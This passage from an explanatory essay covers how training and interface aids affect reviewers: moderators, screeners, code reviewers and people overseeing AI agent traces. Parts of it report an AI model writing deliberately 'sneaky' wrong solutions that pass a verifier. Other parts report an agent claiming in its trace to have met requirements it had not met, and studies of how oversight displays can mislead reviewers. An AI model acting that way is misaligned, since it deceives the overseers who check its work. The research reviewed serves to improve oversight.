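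The benefit for decisions may be much smaller than it looks. Students found 98.6% of the consistent targets but only 74.7% of the varied ones, and Gonzalez and Thomas don't specify whether a missed target counted as a wrong decision. If it did, students were right about 77% of the time after finding a consistent target and 71% after finding a varied one. Most of the difference would then come from finding the targets, and only about six points from applying the rule. The experiment also compared two kinds of search rather than trained and untrained people.

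### Stable and changing material

If automaticity works the same way in policy review, training should help most with consistent material, such as one dialect, one log format or the hiss of one kind of phone line. A reviewer who reads traces from the same AI system every day should learn to find the tool calls without thinking about the layout.

Training should help less with slang and codes that change. Suppose drug dealers write "pizza" when they mean cocaine, then switch to "tickets" once moderators catch on. A moderator's practice with "pizza" no longer helps, and it may even do harm if harmless posts about dinner keep catching her attention, as the old targets apparently did after Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the letters. She might still get better at noticing that a word doesn't fit its sentence. People's overall responses became faster with practice even in searches with changing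 targets, presumably because other parts of the task stayed the same.

No amount of practice will recover a name that a car horn has covered.

### Learning to understand distorted speech

People can learn to decode a consistent distortion very quickly. In *Lexical Information Drives Perceptual Learning of Distorted Speech*, Davis, Johnsrude and colleagues (2005) removed so much detail from recorded sentences that the speech sounded like a harsh whisper. Twelve young adults listened to 30 of these sentences and wrote down what they heard. They identified less than 10% of the words in the first sentence, but averaged 31.6% over the first ten sentences and 43.4% over the next ten. Every sentence was new, so they must have learned something about the distortion.

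In further experiments, some listeners heard or read the correct sentence as feedback after each attempt, then heard the distorted version again. They did better on new sentences than listeners who only heard the distorted version twice, and written feedback worked about as well as a clear recording. Training on distorted nonsense words did not help.

A platform could easily copy this method by playing trainees a noisy clip, asking what they heard, showing them the transcript and playing the clip again. The transcripts would have to be accurate, since a wrong one can make people hear words that aren't there, as happened with the murder recording described earlier.

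But such a course might do little for experienced moderators. According to *Perceptual Learning of Noise-Vocoded Speech Under Divided Attention*, people learning to understand moderately distorted speech make most of their progress in the first ten trials. A moderator who has listened to bad phone recordings for two years has probably learned most of what she can. The course would be more useful for new staff or people moving to an unfamiliar queue.

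Davis and colleagues measured how many words people understood, not how much effort it took. Newer experiments have also measured effort. In *Rapid adaptation to fully intelligible nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort* (Brown, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2020), listening became less effortful with exposure even though people could understand all the speech from the start. But effort also fell when people listened to native speakers, and only the experiment that measured pupil size clearly showed a larger fall for the foreign accent, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task.

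In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, Rovetti, Sumantry and Russo (2023) had 112 people listen in noise to 31 English sentences from a native speaker and 31 from a speaker with a Mandarin accent. Their understanding of both speakers improved by similar amounts. The effort they reported fell only for the Mandarin-accented speaker, and soon reached the level for the native speaker.

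Practice can also reduce effort without improving understanding. Biçer, Başkent and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit and Explicit Voice Training Effects on Speech-on-Speech Perception and Listening Effort*, gave 32 people practice with 400 sentences in one voice, then tested them while a second voice spoke over it. They understood the practised voice no better than an unfamiliar one, but their pupils widened less in some conditions, a sign of less effort. The test used the same sentences as the practice, so it can't show whether the benefit would carry over to new ones.

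These results fit the idea that practice frees capacity, but researchers disagree about how well pupil size or ratings measure effort. None of the listeners had to compare what they heard with a rule, so we don't know whether they would have used any spare capacity for checking.

### Training airport screeners

Airport screeners have to interpret X-ray images in which objects have unfamiliar colours and seem to show through one another, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need initial and regular computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection performance. International regulations require both initial and regular training.

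Some of what people learn from such practice is specific to the objects they practise with. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), Jason McCarley and colleagues had volunteers search X-ray images of bags for knives over five sessions. The volunteers got better at telling bags with knives from bags without them because they got better at recognising a knife when they looked at it, not because they scanned the bags more effectively. They did worse when the experimenters introduced unfamiliar knives.

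A company should therefore test trainees on items they haven't seen. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a suitable test with 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. Half of these items came from the airport's training system and half were new, and each appeared once in an easy view and once rotated. A platform could similarly mix threats from its training course with new ones and play each type in both clean and noisy audio.

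Many airports also train screeners while they work, by inserting stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this exposes screeners to threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. Seeded items could do the same for policy reviewers.

However, inserted images could raise detection without improving decoding. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity made volunteers more reluctant to report a target, rather than less able to recognise one. Short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback counteracted this reluctance. Such practice is useful for reviewers who have become too reluctant to report violations, but it won't help them understand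 a noisy clip.

Baggage screening is also mostly decoding, so these results are weak evidence about checking an item against a complicated policy.

### Training in the rules and reminders to be careful

Practice in decoding won't help reviewers who misunderstand the policy. The Croatian-speaking moderators who approved the cartoon of Serbs as rats, for example, probably needed a better explanation of the rule. Practice with feedback may make reviewers better at checking, which could be why programmers fixed more of an AI agent's silent defects after seeing their first results.

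Telling people to try harder is cheaper than either kind of training, but urging them to be attentive didn't help in the vigilance experiments. An extra instruction can also add to the load, as memorising sentences seems to have done for Robertson's listeners.

One experiment found that directing professional moderators' attention to accuracy helped. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) studied people's tendency to believe a claim more if they have seen it before. They asked 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, to rate how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After some questionnaires, the moderators rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a relative increase of 7.1%.

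Repetition raised the moderators' belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. In signal detection terms, they became more willing to call a headline true, with no clear change in how well they told true from false. A moderator who flags false claims would therefore catch fewer of them, but would also wrongly flag fewer true ones.

Lin and colleagues then tested a remedy on 239 other moderators. Those who first rated the headlines for interest later believed repeated false headlines slightly more than new ones, but those who first rated them for accuracy did not. The size of the benefit is uncertain for moderators, but the researchers found the same pattern in larger samples of the general public in both countries.

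This result is about material that has become too easy to process. Psychologists usually explain the effect of repetition by saying that people find a familiar claim easier to process and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. All the headlines were readable. A moderator who struggles to decode a noisy recording has a different problem, and asking her to think about accuracy won't necessarily give her the attention to do so.

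The remedy also required moderators to judge every headline the first time they saw it, and they may later have remembered their verdicts. A reminder alone, such as an office poster saying "think about accuracy", might not have the same effect.

### Testing whether training restores checking

If a platform trains its moderators on noisy clips and their detection rate rises, they may be decoding more clips, checking more of the ones they decode, or just flagging more. The earlier formula, which multiplies the chances of decoding, checking and recognising a violation, shows how much the first two can differ, again with invented numbers.

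| Noisy clips | Decoded | Checked, if decoded | Recognised, if checked | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 50% |
| After training, if only decoding improves | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 52% |
| After training, if checking also improves | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 69% |

To tell these apart, the platform could randomly assign moderators to practise on either noisy clips or clean versions of the same clips, giving both groups equal practice with the policy. It would then test everyone on new violations and new acceptable clips, in clean and noisy versions, and ask for a transcript after each verdict.

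If practice with noise frees attention for checking, the first group should have a higher d′ on noisy clips, even those that both groups transcribe correctly. The two groups should do about equally well on clean clips. If the first group's detection and false-flag rates both rise while d′ stays the same, the training has only made them more willing to flag.

A higher d′ could still come from extra time rather than extra attention. Suppose training cuts the time a moderator needs to decode a noisy clip from 22 seconds to 15. Under a 30-second limit, she then has 15 seconds for checking instead of 8, and by the earlier formula for time limits, she would be expected to find 78% of the violations she decodes instead of 55%. Her manager might respond to her faster work by cutting the limit to 23 seconds, which would cancel the whole gain. The platform could test whether training also frees attention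 by giving every moderator the same fixed time to reach a verdict after decoding the clip.

It should also repeat the test some months later. Davis and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Altmann and Young in which people who had practised with speeded-up speech still understood it better than beginners a year later, so skill in decoding a stable kind of noise may last. Knowledge of slang will probably go out of date sooner, so the later test should include both old and new terms. If moderators still catch violations in the old slang but miss them in the new, they need an updated glossary rather than a repeat of the course.

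## What interface design can offset

Unlike training, interface design changes the material and tools a reviewer works with. A transcript can spare her most of the work of decoding speech, a marker on a video's timeline can shorten her search, and a highlighted phrase can show her which words to compare with the rule. But these aids can be wrong, and she may have no way to tell.

### Transcripts, translations and sharper images

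The earlier formula suggests that even a mediocre transcript could help with noisy clips. With its invented numbers, a moderator who decodes the clips herself detects 50% of the threats (0.90 × 0.65 × 0.85). If she can check a transcript as well as she checks a clear clip, she detects 81% (0.90 × 0.90) of the threats that the transcript preserves. She therefore detects more threats with the transcript if it preserves more than about 61% of them. The true threshold depends on how much listening effort reduces checking.

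A colleague who knows the dialect could transcribe the clip for a reviewer who knows the policy, so that neither has to decode the speech and check it against the policy at once. However, the platform then pays two people for one verdict, and the reviewer loses the speaker's tone, which may be all that separates a threat from a joke. Playing the clip to the reviewer afterwards would restore the tone, but it wouldn't test the transcript well, because people tend to hear the words a transcript suggests. Having a second person transcribe the clip without seeing the first version is a better test.

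Transcription software is cheaper but can invent text. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that OpenAI's Whisper made up whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts, and some of the invented text was violent. Newer software may do this less.

A fluent mistranslation can remove a violation from the text a moderator reads. Suppose someone posts an idiom that means "we'll bury him", and the software translates it as "we'll miss him". The moderator correctly finds that the translated sentence breaks no rule. More time wouldn't help her, because the translation doesn't contain the threat. With a garbled translation, she would at least have known something was wrong.

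Mistranslation can also make a harmless post look like a violation. In 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them," and Israeli police arrested him.

When a moderator can't read the dialect of a post, a platform could run two independent translation systems and send the post to a native speaker if the translations differ in meaning. This would miss any mistake that both systems make. Translating the sentence back into the dialect is little use because the moderator can't read the result.

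Brightening a dark photo reveals details that the file already contains, but many AI sharpening tools fill in missing details with guesses based on other pictures. In 2020, one of them, PULSE, turned a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. A moderator who sharpens a blurred uniform could see a convincing badge that was never there, so she needs the original image beside the sharpened one.

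### AI answers that are easier to check

AI developers can also train models to write clearer answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct.

When researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to judge. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, contractors made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions the model produced after less training.

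Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model against a much smaller one that classified solutions as correct or incorrect. In its "helpful" role, the large model earned rewards for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and in its "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the small model accepted. Over several rounds of training, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions.

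By the end of training, the model's solutions were only as easy to judge as those it had written before training, although more of them were correct. The model also solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as about 60% and 80%. Contractors got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though in a pilot study with design flaws. This is worrying for red teaming, where the reviewer can't assume that the model is trying to help her.

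Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for their version of the older method. The rewriter usually keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so a reviewer could get a tidier solution that is still wrong. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

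*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also reports that training only for correctness lowered the legibility of reasoning by 2.1 points, as scored by a model. Roytburg and colleagues note that researchers define legibility inconsistently, so this score isn't directly comparable with the results from Kirchner's contractors.

### Finding the relevant part

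A moderator with limited time may have to watch only parts of a long video, and can easily skip a brief violation. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested software at Google that predicts where violations are. The first version drew graphs along the video's timeline for seven policies, with peaks where a violation was likely. The second marked specific segments, covered 18 policies and let moderators accept or reject each suggestion.

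Two ordinary moderators and one more experienced reviewer judged each video, and the researchers treated the experienced reviewer's verdict as correct. The percentages below are relative changes, so a 14.3% increase would raise a detection rate of 60% to about 69%.

| Comparison | Detection rate | Share of flags that were right | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs instead of no hints, all videos | +1.4% | +9.8% | 3,456 |
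| Marked segments added to graphs, all videos | +5.6% | +10.0% | 2,914 |
| Graphs instead of no hints, videos with hints | +3.6% | +4.2% | 3,319 |
| Marked segments added to graphs, videos with hints | +14.3% | +7.0% | 682 |

This looks like better judgement, because a greater readiness to flag would normally have lowered the share of flags that were right. But Deodhar and colleagues don't give margins of error, and the largest gain is based on only about 90 to 140 violating videos. If the experienced reviewers saw the same hints, the hints could also have made the two groups agree more often.

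The graphs cut review time by 14% for violating videos over ten minutes and by 20% for those over half an hour. Adding marked segments increased review time by 3%, but moderators labelled 24% more segments. The researchers didn't measure confidence.

Reddit discussions pose a similar problem because replies branch into many separate conversations. *Needling Through the Threads* (Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) presents Needle, a tool that charts comments, votes and estimated toxicity over time and highlights comments above a chosen toxicity level. Ten Reddit moderators tried it for about an hour on recent posts from their own communities. All ten thought it could help, and eight found the toxicity features useful, although some worried that the scores didn't match their communities' norms.

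The moderators didn't do the same work without Needle, so we can't tell whether it saved time or helped them catch more violations. Its toxicity score may also direct moderators' attention towards rude comments and away from polite harassment.

Another approach is to split the material into smaller pieces. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli ran an experiment in which 50 people reviewed code changes. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), people with greater working memory were better at finding defects that depend on several separate parts of the code. Larger and more complex changes made reviewers perform worse.

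*The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes a controlled experiment in which splitting a code change into smaller pieces made no detectable difference to how many defects reviewers found. The changes were of average size and difficulty, so splitting might still help with very large ones.

### Explanations and checklists

Once a moderator has found the relevant words, software can help her compare them with the rule. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainability and Hate Speech* with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 English posts.

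Each moderator saw 800 posts without help, 800 with a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with a structured explanation. The structured explanation highlighted words in the post and labelled their roles, such as the target of an insult or a dehumanising comparison.

Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post without help. Structured explanations cut this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which would save about 22 minutes over a thousand posts. General descriptions made no difference, probably because these moderators already knew the rules. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they looked at the descriptions only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored them.

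Neither kind of explanation detectably changed accuracy, even for acceptable posts that the software supposedly considered violations or hateful posts with wrong explanations. There was therefore no clear sign that moderators followed bad advice. However, 90% of the posts broke the rules, far more than in most queues, and the researchers didn't measure confidence.

The explanations were also better than software could produce at the time. Calabrese and colleagues took them from a dataset labelled by people and corrected many by hand, because the best published model scored only 53% on a standard measure of explanation quality. A platform with worse explanations might therefore save less time.

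Checklists help by sparing reviewers from having to remember every question they should ask. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) compared developers who reviewed code with no guidance, with a simple checklist, or with a guided checklist that told them what to look at and when. The guided checklist worked better on a simple task, but according to the research magazine Horizons, the simple checklist worked better on a complex task because it let developers navigate the code in their own way.

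Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues also measured cognitive load. The checklist seemed able to reduce load, but participants with higher load did better at detection, perhaps because they were trying harder. Most participants had little experience of code review, so the results may not apply to experts.

A checklist also takes time to use. *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* describes a 30-minute test of medical diagnosis in which people with a checklist did better than those without one in the first half but not in the second. The researchers suggest that the checklist group ran short of time and stopped using it. A moderator with eight seconds left after decoding a noisy clip may not finish a six-question checklist.

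### Three studies of an AI agent's trace

A person reviewing an AI agent's trace has to decode it, find the important steps and check them, all in the same long document. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how to display the trace of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

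In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work using the existing display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. They found the display wordy and repetitive, and they missed small but important errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

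The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" summary linked each claim to a screenshot, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 390 s |
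| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

The specification did best but took longest. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference could be due to easier questions.

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace, so clicking a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

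The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = small-sample correction × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

For example, people who found an error took 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

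| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed it (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (about 0 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when they accepted a correct answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

Each interval shows which true effects are reasonably compatible with the data. The interval for time runs from a very large saving to a slight slowdown, so the new display may not save any time. The interval for accuracy includes both a medium-sized loss and a large gain. The true uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals show, because each person contributed several judgements and the time comparison includes only the cases where people succeeded.

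The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the old display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement came from people wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers, so there is no sign that the new display helped people detect wrong ones.

The new display's effect on confidence may matter more. With the old display, people who wrongly accepted an answer were less confident than those who rightly accepted one, averaging 3.6 against 5.0. A manager could have sent the less confident approvals to a second reviewer and caught some of the mistakes. With the new display, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7, so confidence no longer distinguished wrong approvals from right ones. These averages come from only 11 to 24 judgements each, but a company should check for this effect before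 it adopts a similar display.

The researchers also wrote the new display's annotations by hand. If software had to write them, they could be worse.

### Relying too much on the aid

People in the second study often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks beside the requirements made people more confident in the third study. A tick appeared whenever the agent reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, whether or not it had.

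Highlights can similarly draw attention away from unmarked content. In an invented example, moderators detect 60% of violations without highlights. With them, they detect 90% of the violations the software highlights but only 40% of the rest. If the software highlights 70% of violations, overall detection rises to 75%, and the platform may not notice that its moderators have become worse at finding the others. If people then learn to evade the software, and it highlights only 30% of violations, detection falls to 55%, below the 60% that moderators detect without highlights.

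The evidence that this happens is mixed. In the Google experiment, 56% of the violating segments that moderators labelled didn't overlap with a hint, and moderators accepted only 35% of the hints, about the share that should have been correct. They were clearly still searching on their own, but we don't know how many unmarked violations they would have found without hints. *First Come First Served* (2022) cites a code review experiment in which a comment pointing out one bug did not make reviewers overlook other kinds of bugs.

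One possible remedy is to have reviewers judge an item before they see the software's verdict. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when the software simply explained its advice, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

Judging first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

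Hiding an aid until the moderator has recorded a verdict works better for aids that help her check her judgment than for aids that help her understand the content. If she can't understand a recording, she can't form a useful first opinion, so she needs the transcript from the start. The platform can still hide the label "possible threat" until she has decided. For long videos, Deodhar and colleagues suggest requiring moderators to watch part of each marked segment, which would stop them accepting hints without looking at the footage but wouldn't help with violations that the software missed.

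A platform can measure moderators' over-reliance on hints by seeding the queue with items whose hints are deliberately wrong, including violations with no hint and acceptable items with one. It should compare moderators' verdicts on these items with their verdicts on the same kinds of items with hints turned off. Average accuracy could hide the problem, because the benefit of good hints on most items can outweigh the damage from bad ones.

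### Sending hard items to more time or specialists

Some items will stay hard even with good aids, so a platform may do better to give them more time. Suppose a queue has 800 clear clips and 200 noisy ones, with 30 seconds for each. By the earlier time-limit formula, reviewers find 89% of the violations they decode in clear clips and 55% in noisy ones. Cutting four seconds from each clear clip frees enough time to add 16 seconds to each noisy one. Reviewers then find 83% in clear clips and 91% in noisy ones. If half of the violations are in noisy clips, the overall rate rises from 72% to 87%.

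Extra time won't help a reviewer who doesn't know the dialect or the chemistry, so those items should go to a specialist. But moving them can make violations rarer in the ordinary queue, which could make its reviewers miss more of those that remain. Suppose 1,000 posts contain 20 violations, and half of the violations are among 100 posts in an unfamiliar dialect. If specialists take those 100 posts, 10% of their queue will be violations, but prevalence in the ordinary queue will fall from 2% to 1.1%.

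The platform also has to recognise hard items before anyone reviews them. Software can measure background noise or identify a language fairly easily, but predicting which posts will be difficult to judge is harder. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, tested whether the length of an AI model's reasoning could help predict this. He showed 1,854 American adults pairs of made-up social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a policy. He gave the same task to three AI models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

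People tended to take longer on pairs that the models reasoned about at greater length. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer and all three models wrote much more reasoning. The overall relationship was modest, though. An increase of one standard deviation in the length of a model's reasoning went with about one extra second of human time, compared with a median decision time of 11.2 seconds.

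Davidson suggests using long reasoning by a model as a signal that a post needs human review, but he didn't test whether this would catch more violations. His participants weren't professional moderators, and they compared two readable posts rather than judging one degraded item. Short reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a post is easy to judge, because a model can overlook unfamiliar slang as quickly as a person can.
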